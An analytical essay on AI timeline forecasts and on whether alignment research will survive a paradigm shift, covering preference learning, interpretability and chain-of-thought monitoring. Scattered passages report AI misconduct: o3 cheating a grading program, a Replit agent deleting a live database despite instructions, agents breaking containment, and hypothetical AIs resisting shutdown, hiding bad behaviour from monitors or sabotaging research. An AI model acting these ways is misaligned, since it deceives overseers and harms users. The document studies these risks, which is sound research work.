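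The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already longer than the public's forecast and about 20 minutes short of the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts. The record can only rise, and almost eight months of the year remained. If the horizon doubled just once a year from then on, it would reach almost five hours by the end of December. All three forecasts were therefore very likely too low, and the six-minute gap between experts and superforecasters is much too small to matter.

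An AI forecaster who follows the field full-time made the same kind of mistake. In January 2026, writing for Planned Obsolescence (2026), the forecaster predicted METR's horizon at 50% success, and by early March the prediction already looked too low. The forecaster also made ten predictions about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year, giving five of them an 80% chance and five harder ones a 20% chance. By mid-August, AI had clearly met two of the easier five, playing a Pokémon game as well as a ten-year-old and solving the hardest problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad, and had probably met a third. It had arguably met one of the harder five, producing mathematics good enough for a top journal, but was still far from being able to organise a wedding.

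The forecaster judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than expected. But if the forecaster's odds were perfectly calibrated, four of the easier predictions and one of the harder ones would be expected to come true by December, and the results in August were on course for roughly that. Someone can underestimate the pace of a field and still give reasonable odds on particular events, if the odds allow for that error.

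### Changing forecasts

In the 2022 tournament, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster 1%, and the two groups disagreed most about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group changed the other's views much in four months of discussion, even with payments for persuading others. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and did so more on distant questions, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the next few years.

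One of the superforecasters later wrote that many of the others saw recent progress in AI as the kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. This is a sensible use of a base rate, and it would have been right for most of AI's history. It fails when the field has changed, and telling real change from hype takes some knowledge of what is new.

Further discussion barely narrowed the disagreement. Ezra Karger, who led the tournament, described a follow-up to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about the danger from AI. The worried group, all experts, put the risk of a catastrophe by 2100 at about 25%, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.1%. They spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject and mostly came to understand one another's arguments,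 but hardly changed their estimates. They also looked for questions that events would settle by 2030 and that might bring the two sides together, but they expected the answer to the best one to close the 25-point gap by only about one percentage point.

A forecaster's accuracy on short-run questions may not help predict their long-run views. In the tournament, accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with how dangerous participants thought AI or anything else would be this century.

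Events changed more people's views than argument had. In the first round of the monthly panel, in mid-2025, participants rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. When the institute repeated the question nine months later, the average among people who answered both times had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, but only from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public.

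The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts and closed roughly half of the gap between them. Because the superforecasters started lower, their larger change may not mean that generalists adapt faster. If the evidence from those nine months pointed to a rating of about 8, the superforecasters had more to correct, and the experts' smaller change would suggest that they had been closer to begin with. The scale can't be used to tell which explanation is right until 2040, and the institute had repeated no other question. Individual opinions also changed less than the averages suggest. Almost three-quarters of participants stayed within a point of their first answer, and 11% lowered theirs by more than a point.

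By spring 2026, the superforecasters expected some milestones sooner than the experts did. Their median year for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public. For AI that outperforms nearly all professionals at non-physical work, assuming it arrives this century, the superforecasters said 2047 and the experts 2050. The institute had not asked either question before, so there are no earlier answers to compare. Still, this is a clear change from 2022, when the superforecasters were more sceptical than the experts on every AI result the institute highlighted.

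That change affects whom to ask. In 2022, the superforecasters' record in politics and economics did not indicate that they would be less accurate than AI experts about language models. By 2026, they had seen four years of rapid progress, and newspapers had reported what the experts knew earlier. Experts may have the greatest advantage just before a change becomes obvious, when outsiders also have the least reason to believe them.

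### Predicting which research ideas work

Specialists should have their biggest advantage when judging research ideas, which is part of their daily work. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested this in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025). They took pairs of competing ideas from AI conference papers, such as two ways of getting round a language model's safeguards, and asked which had performed better in the published experiments. Human specialists chose correctly 48.9% of the time on ideas in natural language processing, about the same as chance.

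The task was harder than it sounds because every idea came from a published paper. Researchers had already thrown out the hopeless ideas, so the task didn't measure the specialists' ability to do the same. Wen and colleagues also compared the specialists with an AI system rather than with human generalists, who might have done no better.

But the outcomes were partly predictable. A language model that Wen and colleagues had trained on about 6,000 earlier pairs, and that could look up related papers, chose correctly 64.4% of the time on the same ideas. The descriptions therefore contained clues that the specialists missed or misread. In training, the model had also received the correct answers to thousands of predictions, which no researcher gets.

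## The argument that alignment research is tied to today's AI methods

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their developers or users intend. Most people who do it now study language models. If powerful AI turns out to work differently, they could find that they had spent years on the wrong kind of system. The argument that this is happening has four premises, the last of which depends on the others:

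1. Each alignment agenda, or line of research, depends on something about how developers build AI.
2. A new paradigm could remove what it depends on.
3. Researchers trained on present systems underrate the chance of that.
4. Too much effort therefore goes into work that won't last.

Google DeepMind's safety researchers largely grant the first two. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) first assume that developers will keep building leading AI systems within the current paradigm. If progress stalls, they write, their work will matter less, but the danger will also be smaller. If a new paradigm takes over, many of their plans "will no longer be appropriate".

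### What each agenda depends on

An alignment research agenda can depend on an AI system's architecture (how the parts of the network fit together), on how developers train it, or on its use of human-readable text. These can change separately. For example, developers could replace the transformer and still train its replacement to predict human writing, or keep the transformer and train it mostly by trial and error.

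| Agenda | Architecture | Training method | Human-readable text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human preferences | Almost any trainable network | Works best on a model that already imitates people | Useful, but people can also rate images or movements |
| Training on written principles | Almost any network that can process language | Same as above | Essential, since the model has to understand the principles |
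| Interpretability | Tools often need rebuilding for a new design | Easier if the network stays fixed while people study it | Not essential |
| Reading a model's written reasoning | The model must do its long reasoning in words | Training must not teach it to hide its reasons | Essential |
| Mathematical theories of agents | None in particular | None in particular | Not needed, but the AI must resemble the agents in the theory |

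Training on human preferences depends on imitation more than it may seem to. People compare pairs of answers, and developers use their choices to train a second model, which scores answers to predict which ones people would prefer. The developers then adjust the language model towards answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for differing from the original model. Suppose the original gives answer *y* with probability *P*₀(*y*), the score is *r*(*y*), and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal result is a model that gives *y* with a probability proportional to *P*₀(*y*) × e^(*r*(*y*)/*β*).

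If a model gives a good answer 1% of the time and a bad one otherwise, and the good answer scores 5 points higher with *β* = 1, training raises the good answer's share to 60%. If that share had started at 10⁻⁵⁰, the same training would raise it only to about 10⁻⁴⁸. The method can make good behaviour more common when the model already shows it, but it can hardly produce good behaviour that the model doesn't already show.

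In *Foom & Doom 2*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) uses made-up numbers to illustrate how much pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, contributes to its abilities. An untrained network might have a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of writing a correct proof of a hard theorem. Pretraining might raise that to 0.1%, preference training to 1%, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to 30%. Pretraining would then supply 47 of the 49.5 factors of ten, or about 95% of the improvement on a logarithmic scale. Byrnes warns that imitating text would matter less if developers greatly expanded the reinforcement learning.

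Training on written principles also depends on the model having learned from human writing. Developers have the model judge answers against a list of rules, which works only if it has learned from that writing to read the rules roughly as a person would.

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network is doing from its internal activity. A new architecture might force them to rebuild their tools, but any neural network has internal activity to study. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) supports this work but doubts that it will be enough. Soares wrote in 2022 that it would solve the hardest problems only if the tools kept working on the difficult concepts of a much more capable AI, the AI's architecture made it easy to direct at a chosen concept, and people understood it well enough to do so.

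Reading a model's written reasoning is probably the most fragile agenda. A person or another AI checks the reasoning for signs of bad intentions. Developers could make this impossible without any paradigm shift by letting models pass strings of numbers from one step to the next instead of words. They could also undermine it by accident. Shah and colleagues warn that training a system on a monitor's verdicts could teach it to hide bad behaviour instead of avoiding it.

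### The case for present methods

In a 2016 essay on what he called prosaic AI alignment, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued for working on existing methods. A prosaic AI would match human abilities without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. Christiano put the chance of this above 10%. He thought that was high enough to make prosaic AI the largest focus of alignment research, because nobody would know how to align such a system if it arrived the next day.

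Christiano argued that researchers could start without knowing exactly how the system would work. If the most likely design has a 25% chance of being the right one, someone who works on it has a 25% chance of working on the right problem, so knowing the design in advance could make them at most four times as productive. He also expected lessons to carry over, because any advanced AI would probably use many of the same techniques. If alignment proved impossible for prosaic AI, learning that early would also help, because it could persuade developers to slow down or look for another approach.

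Christiano expected a prosaic AI to learn mainly by reinforcement learning. Language models instead got most of their early abilities by imitating text, and preference training now relies on this. Christiano foresaw the general direction of AI but missed this important detail, which supports his advice that researchers not depend on details.

Shah and colleagues made a similar case in 2025, when there was much more to test. They thought powerful AI could arrive by 2030, so they favoured methods that developers could apply at short notice over theoretical guarantees that might not be ready. They also wanted to test those methods on each new generation of models and fix what failed. This approach depends on their assumption that abilities won't jump suddenly while computing power and research effort rise gradually.

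They give several reasons to expect no paradigm shift soon. Companies have invested heavily in equipment and staff suited to current methods, funders have little reason to back alternatives while those methods keep improving, and no alternative is close to competitive. They concede that rising costs could make investors look for something cheaper, and that many paradigm shifts have happened before.

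But DeepMind's definition of the current paradigm is very broad. It covers scaling up computation and data, using learning and search to exploit them, and finding more efficient algorithms. One of DeepMind's examples is AlphaGo, which combined reinforcement learning with search. Byrnes thinks the next kind of AI will have more in common with MuZero, a later DeepMind program in the same tradition, than with language models. Such a system could fit much of DeepMind's definition without the imitation of people that preference training depends on.

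Astral Codex Ten arranges the advances behind language models as a family tree and argues that a new paradigm would probably branch off after neural networks, and perhaps after deep learning. It would then share those ancestors with today's models, so interpretability could carry over better than methods that need a model to reason in English.

Researchers can also choose problems that are likely to last. MIRI is best known for theory, but its 2016 talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* introduced a project based on the assumption that future AI might resemble the machine learning of the time. The project's agenda (Taylor et al., 2016) required solutions to work on systems far more capable than any that existed, and not to rely on a system failing to discover some fact or think of some strategy.

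### Byrnes on brain-like AI

Byrnes expects that language models will never reach superintelligence and that someone will eventually find a learning algorithm that works more like the brain. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he cites the brain as proof that such an algorithm exists. The brain's design fits into a small genome and evolved for life on the African savannah, yet people used it to invent farming, computers and rockets. He guesses that a brain-like AI could run on a single gaming graphics chip, and he thinks it could go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent within two years.

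Byrnes argues that current alignment methods would fail on a brain-like AI because it wouldn't learn by imitation. When a language model learns that people write a certain word in a certain place, it becomes more likely to write that word there. A brain-like AI would only learn that people do this. Similarly, someone who sees Ahmed queueing for ice cream learns that queueing gets you ice cream, but has no reason to join the queue unless they already want some.

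The AI's goals would come from its reward function, the rule that programmers write to score its behaviour. Byrnes thinks nobody knows how to write a safe one. If people reward behaviour that looks good to them, the AI could learn either not to do bad things or not to get caught, and he expects it to learn not to get caught. The penalty in preference training wouldn't help, because it keeps a model close to one that imitates people, and here there would be no such model.

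He also doubts that AI systems could help people supervise more capable ones. Shah and colleagues call this method amplified oversight and rely on it heavily. A brain-like AI would keep learning while it worked. If it had spent six months planning a company, another AI couldn't judge one of its decisions without learning most of what the first had learned. Checking one decision in a thousand might then take almost as much work as checking them all.

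Byrnes argues in detail that today's methods would fail on a brain-like AI, but he doesn't make a case that we will get one. He says he won't argue for his belief that language models can't reach superintelligence. He also predicted that they would remain everyday research tools, like software libraries, and never become autonomous researchers. That prediction looks doubtful given AI's recent results in mathematics and programming. He infers much about a brain-like AI's algorithm from the brain, but he says that dozens of theories of the human cortex disagree with one another.

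Recent progress hasn't ended the debate. *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* happened because the interviewer was surprised that Anthropic's Claude Code had become so capable while still behaving well. Even so, the interviewer and Byrnes discussed brain-like AI as a "qualitatively different next-generation AI".

If Byrnes is right, researchers need to prepare while the new paradigm still looks unimportant. He studies how the brain produces compassion and respect for norms, hoping to build something similar into a reward function.

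### Soares on capabilities outrunning alignment

Current alignment research could also fail even if no new paradigm arrives. Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), predicts that at some point an AI will become able to apply its skills far beyond its training and will master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. He doesn't expect its good behaviour to extend nearly as far. This "sharp left turn", as he calls it, would be a sudden jump in ability, and it could happen to a system built with familiar methods.

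Soares draws a comparison with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had more descendants, but they evolved hunger and sexual desire, not a wish to maximise their descendants. Once people were clever enough to understand the difference, they invented contraception. Soares argues that many different tasks teach an AI the same lessons about how to reason well, because mistakes have bad results, but that no similar feedback from the world corrects a goal its developers didn't intend.

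He imagines a company that has trained its AI to follow instructions, accept being shut down and answer moral questions correctly. The AI passes every test. Then its abilities improve suddenly, and it begins to resist shutdown because shutdown would interfere with its goals. The company could not have foreseen this by running more of the same tests.

Critics can reply that natural selection was not an attempt to make people care about having descendants, whereas developers can look for bad goals in an AI and train against them. Each step of training could improve the AI's goals as well as its skills. Soares accepts that developers have this advantage, but he expects an AI to make many of its later gains outside of training, just as humans built up most of their knowledge through culture rather than genes.

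Byrnes reviews the dispute in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* and sets out the opposite view, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. He traces the disagreement partly to different assumptions about whether AI will work under close human supervision or largely on its own.

The theory is hard to test. Soares said that good answers to moral questions would be little evidence against it, and that he expected little further warning before the leap. He allowed that an AI might change his mind by passing some level of ability without a leap. But he didn't say what level, so nobody can tell whether AI systems, which have become much more capable since 2022, have passed it.

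### Theories of agents and their own assumptions

Some researchers try not to depend on any particular AI method. They look for mathematics that would describe any agent, meaning anything that pursues goals, whatever it is made of. In *Why Agent Foundations?*, John Wentworth describes a group who think alignment can't make much progress until someone answers basic questions, such as what it means for part of the world to optimise something.

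Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, compares this work to the theory of computation. In 1936, before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer, Alan Turing worked out what any computer could do, and his results still hold for computers made of quite different parts. Altair doesn't run experiments on current AI because he doesn't think it shows the kind of powerful agency he wants to understand.

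One commenter on Altair's post objected that computation may be unusual in having such a neat theory. The commenter also asked why anyone should trust a theory of agents that can't be tested on people or current AI, the closest existing things to powerful agents. Another commenter answered that information theory and several ideas in physics began as pure thought, and that most experiments also produce nothing useful. But scientists came to rely on the physics ideas only after checking them against observations.

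Much of the older theory treats an agent as an explicit maximiser, which gives every outcome a numerical value, called its utility, and picks the action with the highest expected utility. One argument for this model uses an example called a money pump. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A trader could charge them a penny for each swap and repeat the cycle until they ran out of money. Under some further conditions, anyone who can't be exploited like this behaves as if they were maximising expected utility.

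In episode 15 of AXRP (2022), a podcast about AI safety research, Wentworth recalls trying to find the utility function of an ideal financial market, which nobody can exploit for a guaranteed profit. He came across a proof that such a market needn't have one, because its behaviour depends on how wealth is divided among its traders, and trading changes that division. A system made of several competing parts can therefore be impossible to exploit without acting like a single agent maximising a utility function.

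Language models didn't obviously fit the maximiser model either, since no part of their design contained an explicit goal for the world. Reinforcement learning has since made them more persistent in pursuing tasks, so the maximiser model may now fit them better. Byrnes expects future AI to be more goal-driven, but he still thinks some theorists simply assume that an AI would care only about outcomes. He argues that it can also care about how it acts, just as a person can sincerely want to be a good friend.

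Agent theorists have questioned their assumptions too. *Embedded Agency* (2019) starts from the problem that traditional models assume an agent is outside its environment, has a complete picture of that environment, and doesn't need to reason about itself. A real AI is part of the world it acts on and has to use a model smaller than that world. Research on this problem should apply to more kinds of AI than a theory of ideal maximisers would, but it is less finished. Soares, who favours this research, estimated that at its recent pace it would take a century to produce the understanding that alignment needs.

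### The trade-off in numbers

Suppose alignment research on present methods is worth 1 if no paradigm shift comes before powerful AI. Let *p* be the chance of a shift and *r* the fraction of the research's value that would survive one. The expected value is then (1 − *p*) + *pr*.

| Chance of a shift | Nothing survives | 30% survives | 70% survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
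| 40% | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.76 |

Let *q* be the value of spending the same effort on work that doesn't depend on the method, relative to the value of present-method work if no shift occurs. If a theory would be worth five times as much as the present-method work but has only a 10% chance of being ready in time, *q* is 0.5. If 30% of the present-method work's value would survive a shift (*r* = 0.3), that work is the better choice when the probability of a shift, *p*, is 40%, but not when it is 80%. The two options are equal when *p* = (1 − *q*)/(1 − *r*), or about 71%. If 70% would survive, present-method work is better however likely a shift is. People who argue only about whether a shift is coming therefore leave out how much of the work's value would survive it.

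The formula leaves out the time available for researchers to redo their work after a shift. If they could rebuild half of what the shift destroyed before the new systems became dangerous, the value at an 80% chance of a shift would rise from 0.44 to 0.72. Shah and colleagues expect gradual progress to provide that time. Byrnes expects two years or less, and perhaps none.

It also treats every future as equally important. Christiano guessed that an hour of alignment work matters about ten times as much if advanced AI arrives within 15 years, which is also when a prosaic system is most likely. If futures without a shift counted ten times as much as futures with one, work on present methods would be worth 0.80 even at an 80% chance of a shift. Byrnes, however, thinks the world before the shift is the lesser problem. If futures with a shift counted ten times as much instead, the same work would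 be worth only 0.39 at a 40% chance of a shift.

*q* also varies between futures. If a new paradigm produced AI that explicitly maximised something, the older theories of agents would become more useful. The value of some supposedly neutral work therefore depends partly on a particular kind of shift happening.

Shah and colleagues expect AI to eventually do most alignment research itself, and hope that each aligned system will help to align the next. Alignment work on language models would then need to stay useful only until those models could take over the research, even if later systems were completely different. But Shah and colleagues note that the models would have to be truly aligned, because sabotaged research may be hard to detect. Byrnes expects that language models won't be good enough to do the research, and thinks that any brain-like AI able to help could invent superintelligence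 more easily than it could solve alignment.

The formula also compares two uses of the same effort, but a field can divide its people between them. Soares said he would be more hopeful about a hundred largely unrelated agendas than about the current mix, even if he doubted each one. The first few people to work on a neglected approach may add more than the thousandth person to study language models, whichever approach is better on average.

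### Whether researchers underrate a shift

Byrnes provides the most direct support for the third premise. He estimates that over 95% of people in AI alignment, safety and governance expect language models to lead smoothly to superintelligence. He writes that many of them agree, if asked, that AI methods could change, but answer every other question as if the methods won't. This is one critic's impression, and he cites no survey.

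Some researchers have considered the possibility of a paradigm shift. One who replied to Byrnes gave a 65% chance that, if AGI arrived before 2035, language models would be the main route to it. That researcher said most of their work assumed only that AI could be trained and would improve fairly gradually. They also thought that people in AI safety somewhat underrate sudden large advances. Shah and colleagues expect the current paradigm to continue. They may be wrong, but they argued for this openly and said what would follow if the paradigm changed.

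Even if alignment researchers underestimate the chance of a paradigm shift, their training may not be the cause. As with the AI experts in the 2022 tournament, they may have formed their expectations before their training, since people who expect language models to last have more reason to study them. The surveys of AI researchers found no clear link between seniority and expected dates, but they didn't ask about paradigm shifts.

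The argument's other premises don't depend on this one, because too much effort could go into work that won't last even if nobody misjudges the chance of a shift. A researcher could correctly put that chance at 80% and still work on language models, since they are available to experiment on and employers pay people to study them.

Researchers could also underestimate the chance of a shift and still choose the right work. Suppose they thought the chance was 10% when it was really 40%, and that present-method work would keep 30% of its value after a shift. They would value that work at 0.93 instead of 0.72. Both figures are above the alternative's value of 0.5, so correcting the mistake wouldn't change what they should do. It would if the true chance were above 71%.

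## Which alignment methods have survived changes in AI

The case for working on present methods depends partly on how much of that work would outlast a paradigm shift. Nobody can measure this in advance, but past changes in AI give some idea. In 2016 and 2017, when researchers were developing several of the alignment methods that companies now use, the most celebrated AI systems played games or labelled pictures. Today's leading systems are language models.

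Applying an alignment method to a different kind of AI tests its transfer, or how well it still works there. Putting the same model in a new situation, such as letting a chatbot operate a computer, is a separate test, and a method can pass either one and fail the other.

### Learning from human preferences

Training on human preferences is the clearest success. Christiano, Leike and colleagues developed it on simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They wanted to teach tasks that people can recognise but can't easily demonstrate or define with a formula, such as a backflip by a one-legged robot.

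A person watched two clips of the robot, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. As with language models, a scoring network called the reward model learned to predict these choices. If two clips score *R*₁ and *R*₂, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is e^*R*₁/(e^*R*₁ + e^*R*₂). A clip that scores one point higher should win 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher should win 88%. A second network controlled the robot and was trained by reinforcement learning to earn high scores. People kept comparing new clips as the robot's behaviour changed.

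With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight robot tasks, although the latter had access to the true reward. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. The method did better than ordinary reinforcement learning on a driving game but never got past the first level of Qbert. The backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time.

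These robots and game players started from random behaviour, with no human examples to imitate, so preference training doesn't always need a model that already imitates people. It can teach a simple skill if some random movements are slightly better than others, because people can reward the better ones. Essay writing would be much harder to teach this way, because random letters would almost never produce a slightly better essay to reward.

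*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) added human demonstrations to learning from human preferences. The combination beat imitation alone in seven of nine games. Developers later trained language models in a similar way, first by imitation and then from preferences.

In 2019 Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI, three of whom had worked on the 2017 paper, tried the method on GPT-2. About 5,000 human comparisons were enough to train the model to continue a text in a chosen style. But when trained to summarize with 60,000 comparisons, it mostly copied whole sentences from the original, perhaps because the people judging it relied on simple rules of thumb. By 2022, OpenAI had used the method to train InstructGPT. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which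 had 175 billion.

OpenAI kept the central idea of the 2017 version, a reward model that learns from comparisons, but changed most of the rest. People compared pieces of writing instead of video clips, and training started from a network that could already write. OpenAI also added the penalty for differing from that network.

The method's main weakness also carried over to language models. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of what people wanted. On the game Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so rallies never ended. In 2020 Nisan Stiennon and colleagues found a similar problem in language models trained to write summaries. As training raised the reward model's scores, people liked the summaries more at first but eventually liked them less.

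Byrnes worries about a brain-like AI that learns mainly by reinforcement. Developers could probably apply preference learning to such an AI, since the method began with systems trained by reinforcement. But it might not make the AI safe, and the Pong player is a harmless example of the kind of failure Byrnes expects.

### The problem list of 2016

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues described five ways an AI system could cause accidents, and illustrated them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. They discussed only reinforcement learning and supervised learning (learning from labelled examples), but expected other kinds of AI to have similar problems.

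| Problem | Example with the cleaning robot | Similar problem with language models |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | It knocks over a vase because that route is faster | A coding agent deletes data that it should have left alone |
| Reward hacking | It switches off its camera so that it sees no mess | A model tricks the program that grades its work |
| Scalable oversight | It can't ask about every object it might throw away | People can't check every step of a long piece of work |
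| Safe exploration | It tries putting a wet mop in an electrical socket | Agents break containment and disrupt the public internet |
| Distributional shift | It uses office habits on a factory floor | Safety training from chats fails when a model uses tools |

The match is loosest for safe exploration, which concerns the harm a system does while learning by trial and error. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises MIT Technology Review's reporting on the containment failures but doesn't say whether the agents were still in training.

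Reward hacking is the clearest case of a problem that persisted. In 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had tried to cheat in 39 of 128 attempts at RE-Bench's machine learning problems. When asked to make a program faster, o3 found the correct answer that the grading program had already computed and returned it instead of doing the calculation. o3 had very little in common with an AI that plays Pong, but both found a way to score well without doing what people wanted.

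The solutions proposed for side effects fared worse. One idea was to penalise a system for changing its surroundings. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for moving a box and loses 2 for every other object that is no longer where it started. The penalty gives it a reason to walk round a vase in its path. But if someone in the room is about to rearrange six chairs, the robot would lose 12 points, so it would do better to abandon the box and stop them.

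Amodei and colleagues noticed this flaw and suggested comparing the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still. The chairs would have moved anyway, so the robot would not be penalized. But standing still isn't always harmless, for example if the robot is halfway through lifting something heavy. The result also depends on how the programmer describes the room, since a spinning fan could count as constant change or as no change.

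Another proposal was to penalise a robot for having influence over its surroundings, even if it never used that influence. The standard mathematical measure of influence is based on how precisely the robot can control what happens, not how much the outcome matters. A switch that cuts the power to a million homes counts as very little influence because it has only two settings.

Researchers tried some of these ideas in small simulated worlds. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes one test in which a system had to cross a room without doing anything irreversible. It also presents inverse reward design, in which a system treats the goal it receives as incomplete, as a reason for optimism. But penalties on side effects have had little visible role in training language models. Such a penalty requires a description of everything that could change, and nobody can write one for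 an agent working on a company's computers.

Developers can instead tell a language model not to delete anything without permission. Amodei and colleagues wrote that designers want a system to do its task "subject to common-sense constraints", and language models picked up much of that common sense from text. This made the penalties less necessary, but it did not solve the problem. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database despite an instruction to change nothing.

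A penalty with a similar purpose did become common in preference training, where the model is penalized for differing from the original model. This also discourages departures from a familiar starting point, but it measures changes in the model's answers rather than in the world.

The list of problems has stayed in use for years, but it may be incomplete. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of the five problems with real accidents and argued that existing frameworks leave out important parts of what went wrong.

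### Interpretability, from pictures to text

Interpretability researchers began with networks that recognised pictures. They often studied single neurons in one called InceptionV1 by finding the images that activated each neuron most. Some neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, and the most famous responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with fewer neurons than concepts to represent uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts.

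If that was right, reading neurons one by one couldn't work. The method seemed to work even worse on language models. In 2023 researchers at Anthropic rated the neurons of a small language model for interpretability on a 14-point scale, and the median neuron scored zero. An OpenAI project found that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Many researchers switched to sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to separate a model's activity into simpler parts. Researchers still aimed to understand networks when they moved from pictures to text, but the original technique seemed to have failed.

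Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers gave up on neurons too soon. He helped discover some of the evidence for superposition and started the OpenAI project, but he now blames InceptionV1's confusing neurons mainly on flaws in its architecture and on weak tools. When he retrained the network with ordinary architectural improvements, keeping its size and data the same, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. He found that the neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape that both contain.

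Cammarata reports similar results for language models. He estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand 2% to 4%. Some jobs look unrelated until you see how they developed. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself".

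He calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how strictly one defines a single job. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay is little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that more than 99.99% of what happens inside the best models is still unexplained. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, because knowing what each neuron responds to is far from knowing how billions of connections combine to produce a decision.

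*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), by the blogger testingthewaters, adds that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the results apply to those companies' models, whose architectures are secret. The blogger expects at least some of the results to transfer.

If Cammarata is right, the original technique could have transferred all along, and it looked hopeless only because the tools were weak and one early network had architectural flaws. His case also complicates the idea that deep expertise makes researchers less open to changing their minds. He was one of the specialists who helped establish the mistaken view, and he says he had found the evidence for it convincing. He took years to change his mind, but he did so by returning to the network he knew best.

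### Interpretability beyond transformers

Two recent recurrent networks, Mamba and RWKV, predict text about as well as transformers of the same size. A transformer looks back at all the earlier text each time it writes a word, which takes more computation as the text gets longer. A recurrent network instead carries forward a summary of fixed size, called its state.

*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tested three tools developed for transformers on these recurrent networks. The first, steering, adds a pattern to a model's internal activity to make a behaviour more or less likely. The researchers found the pattern by comparing the model's activity on answers that showed the behaviour with its activity on answers that didn't. In one question, the model had to say whether it would agree to be changed to use more slang.

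Steering worked moderately well on both recurrent networks and transformers. It changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 15 percentage points in Mamba and 20 in BTLM, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text. In both models, it had little or no effect on some behaviours, such as flattery. Among larger models, steering had a weaker but more consistent effect on RWKV than on the transformer Llama 2 for some behaviours. Steering a recurrent network through its state, which a transformer doesn't have, also worked. Combining the two methods was only slightly more effective than using one.

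The second tool, the tuned lens, shows which word a network would predict if it stopped partway through its layers. The predictions of Mamba and RWKV improved from one layer to the next, as they do in transformers. The tool works on all three designs because each of their layers adds a correction to a running total. An architecture without that feature might need a different tool.

The last test is the most relevant to safety. Paulo and colleagues trained Mamba to answer questions correctly when the name Alice appeared and incorrectly when the name Bob appeared. They then trained probes, simple formulas that read a network's internal activity, to recognise correct answers in easy questions with Alice. On hard questions with Bob, the better probes ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The network's activity contained the right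 answer even though its output was wrong, and earlier work had found the same in transformers.

Other studies of Mamba had similar results. In 2024 Arnab Sen Sharma, David Atkinson and David Bau found that factual recall happens in much the same places in Mamba as in transformers, and that a method for editing facts in transformers also works on Mamba. Junxuan Wang and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to extract concepts from Mamba and a transformer, and found that most of them were similar.

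All of these networks learned by predicting the next word of human text, so only one of the three things that alignment agendas depend on had changed. The models were also small, with at most about seven billion weights in Paulo and colleagues' study. Diffusion language models, which start with a blank or scrambled passage and refine many words at once, would be a somewhat harder test of these methods because they also learn differently. A system that learned mainly by acting in the world would be an even harder test, because its internal activity might not correspond to anything people have words for.

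### Models that reason without writing

Reading a model's written reasoning is a much newer method. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues explained why it works. A transformer passes information through a fixed number of layers for each word it writes. Suppose a network has 100 layers and each can do one step of a calculation. A problem with 1,000 sequential steps would then require the network to write at least ten words, because it can return to the first layer only through what it has already written. On hard enough problems, the text therefore has to carry some of the reasoning.

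This argument assumes that the task is too hard for the model to do without writing out its reasoning, that it writes in language people can follow, and that training hasn't made the written reasoning diverge from how the model decides. Korbak and colleagues called the method fragile because any of these assumptions could stop being true.

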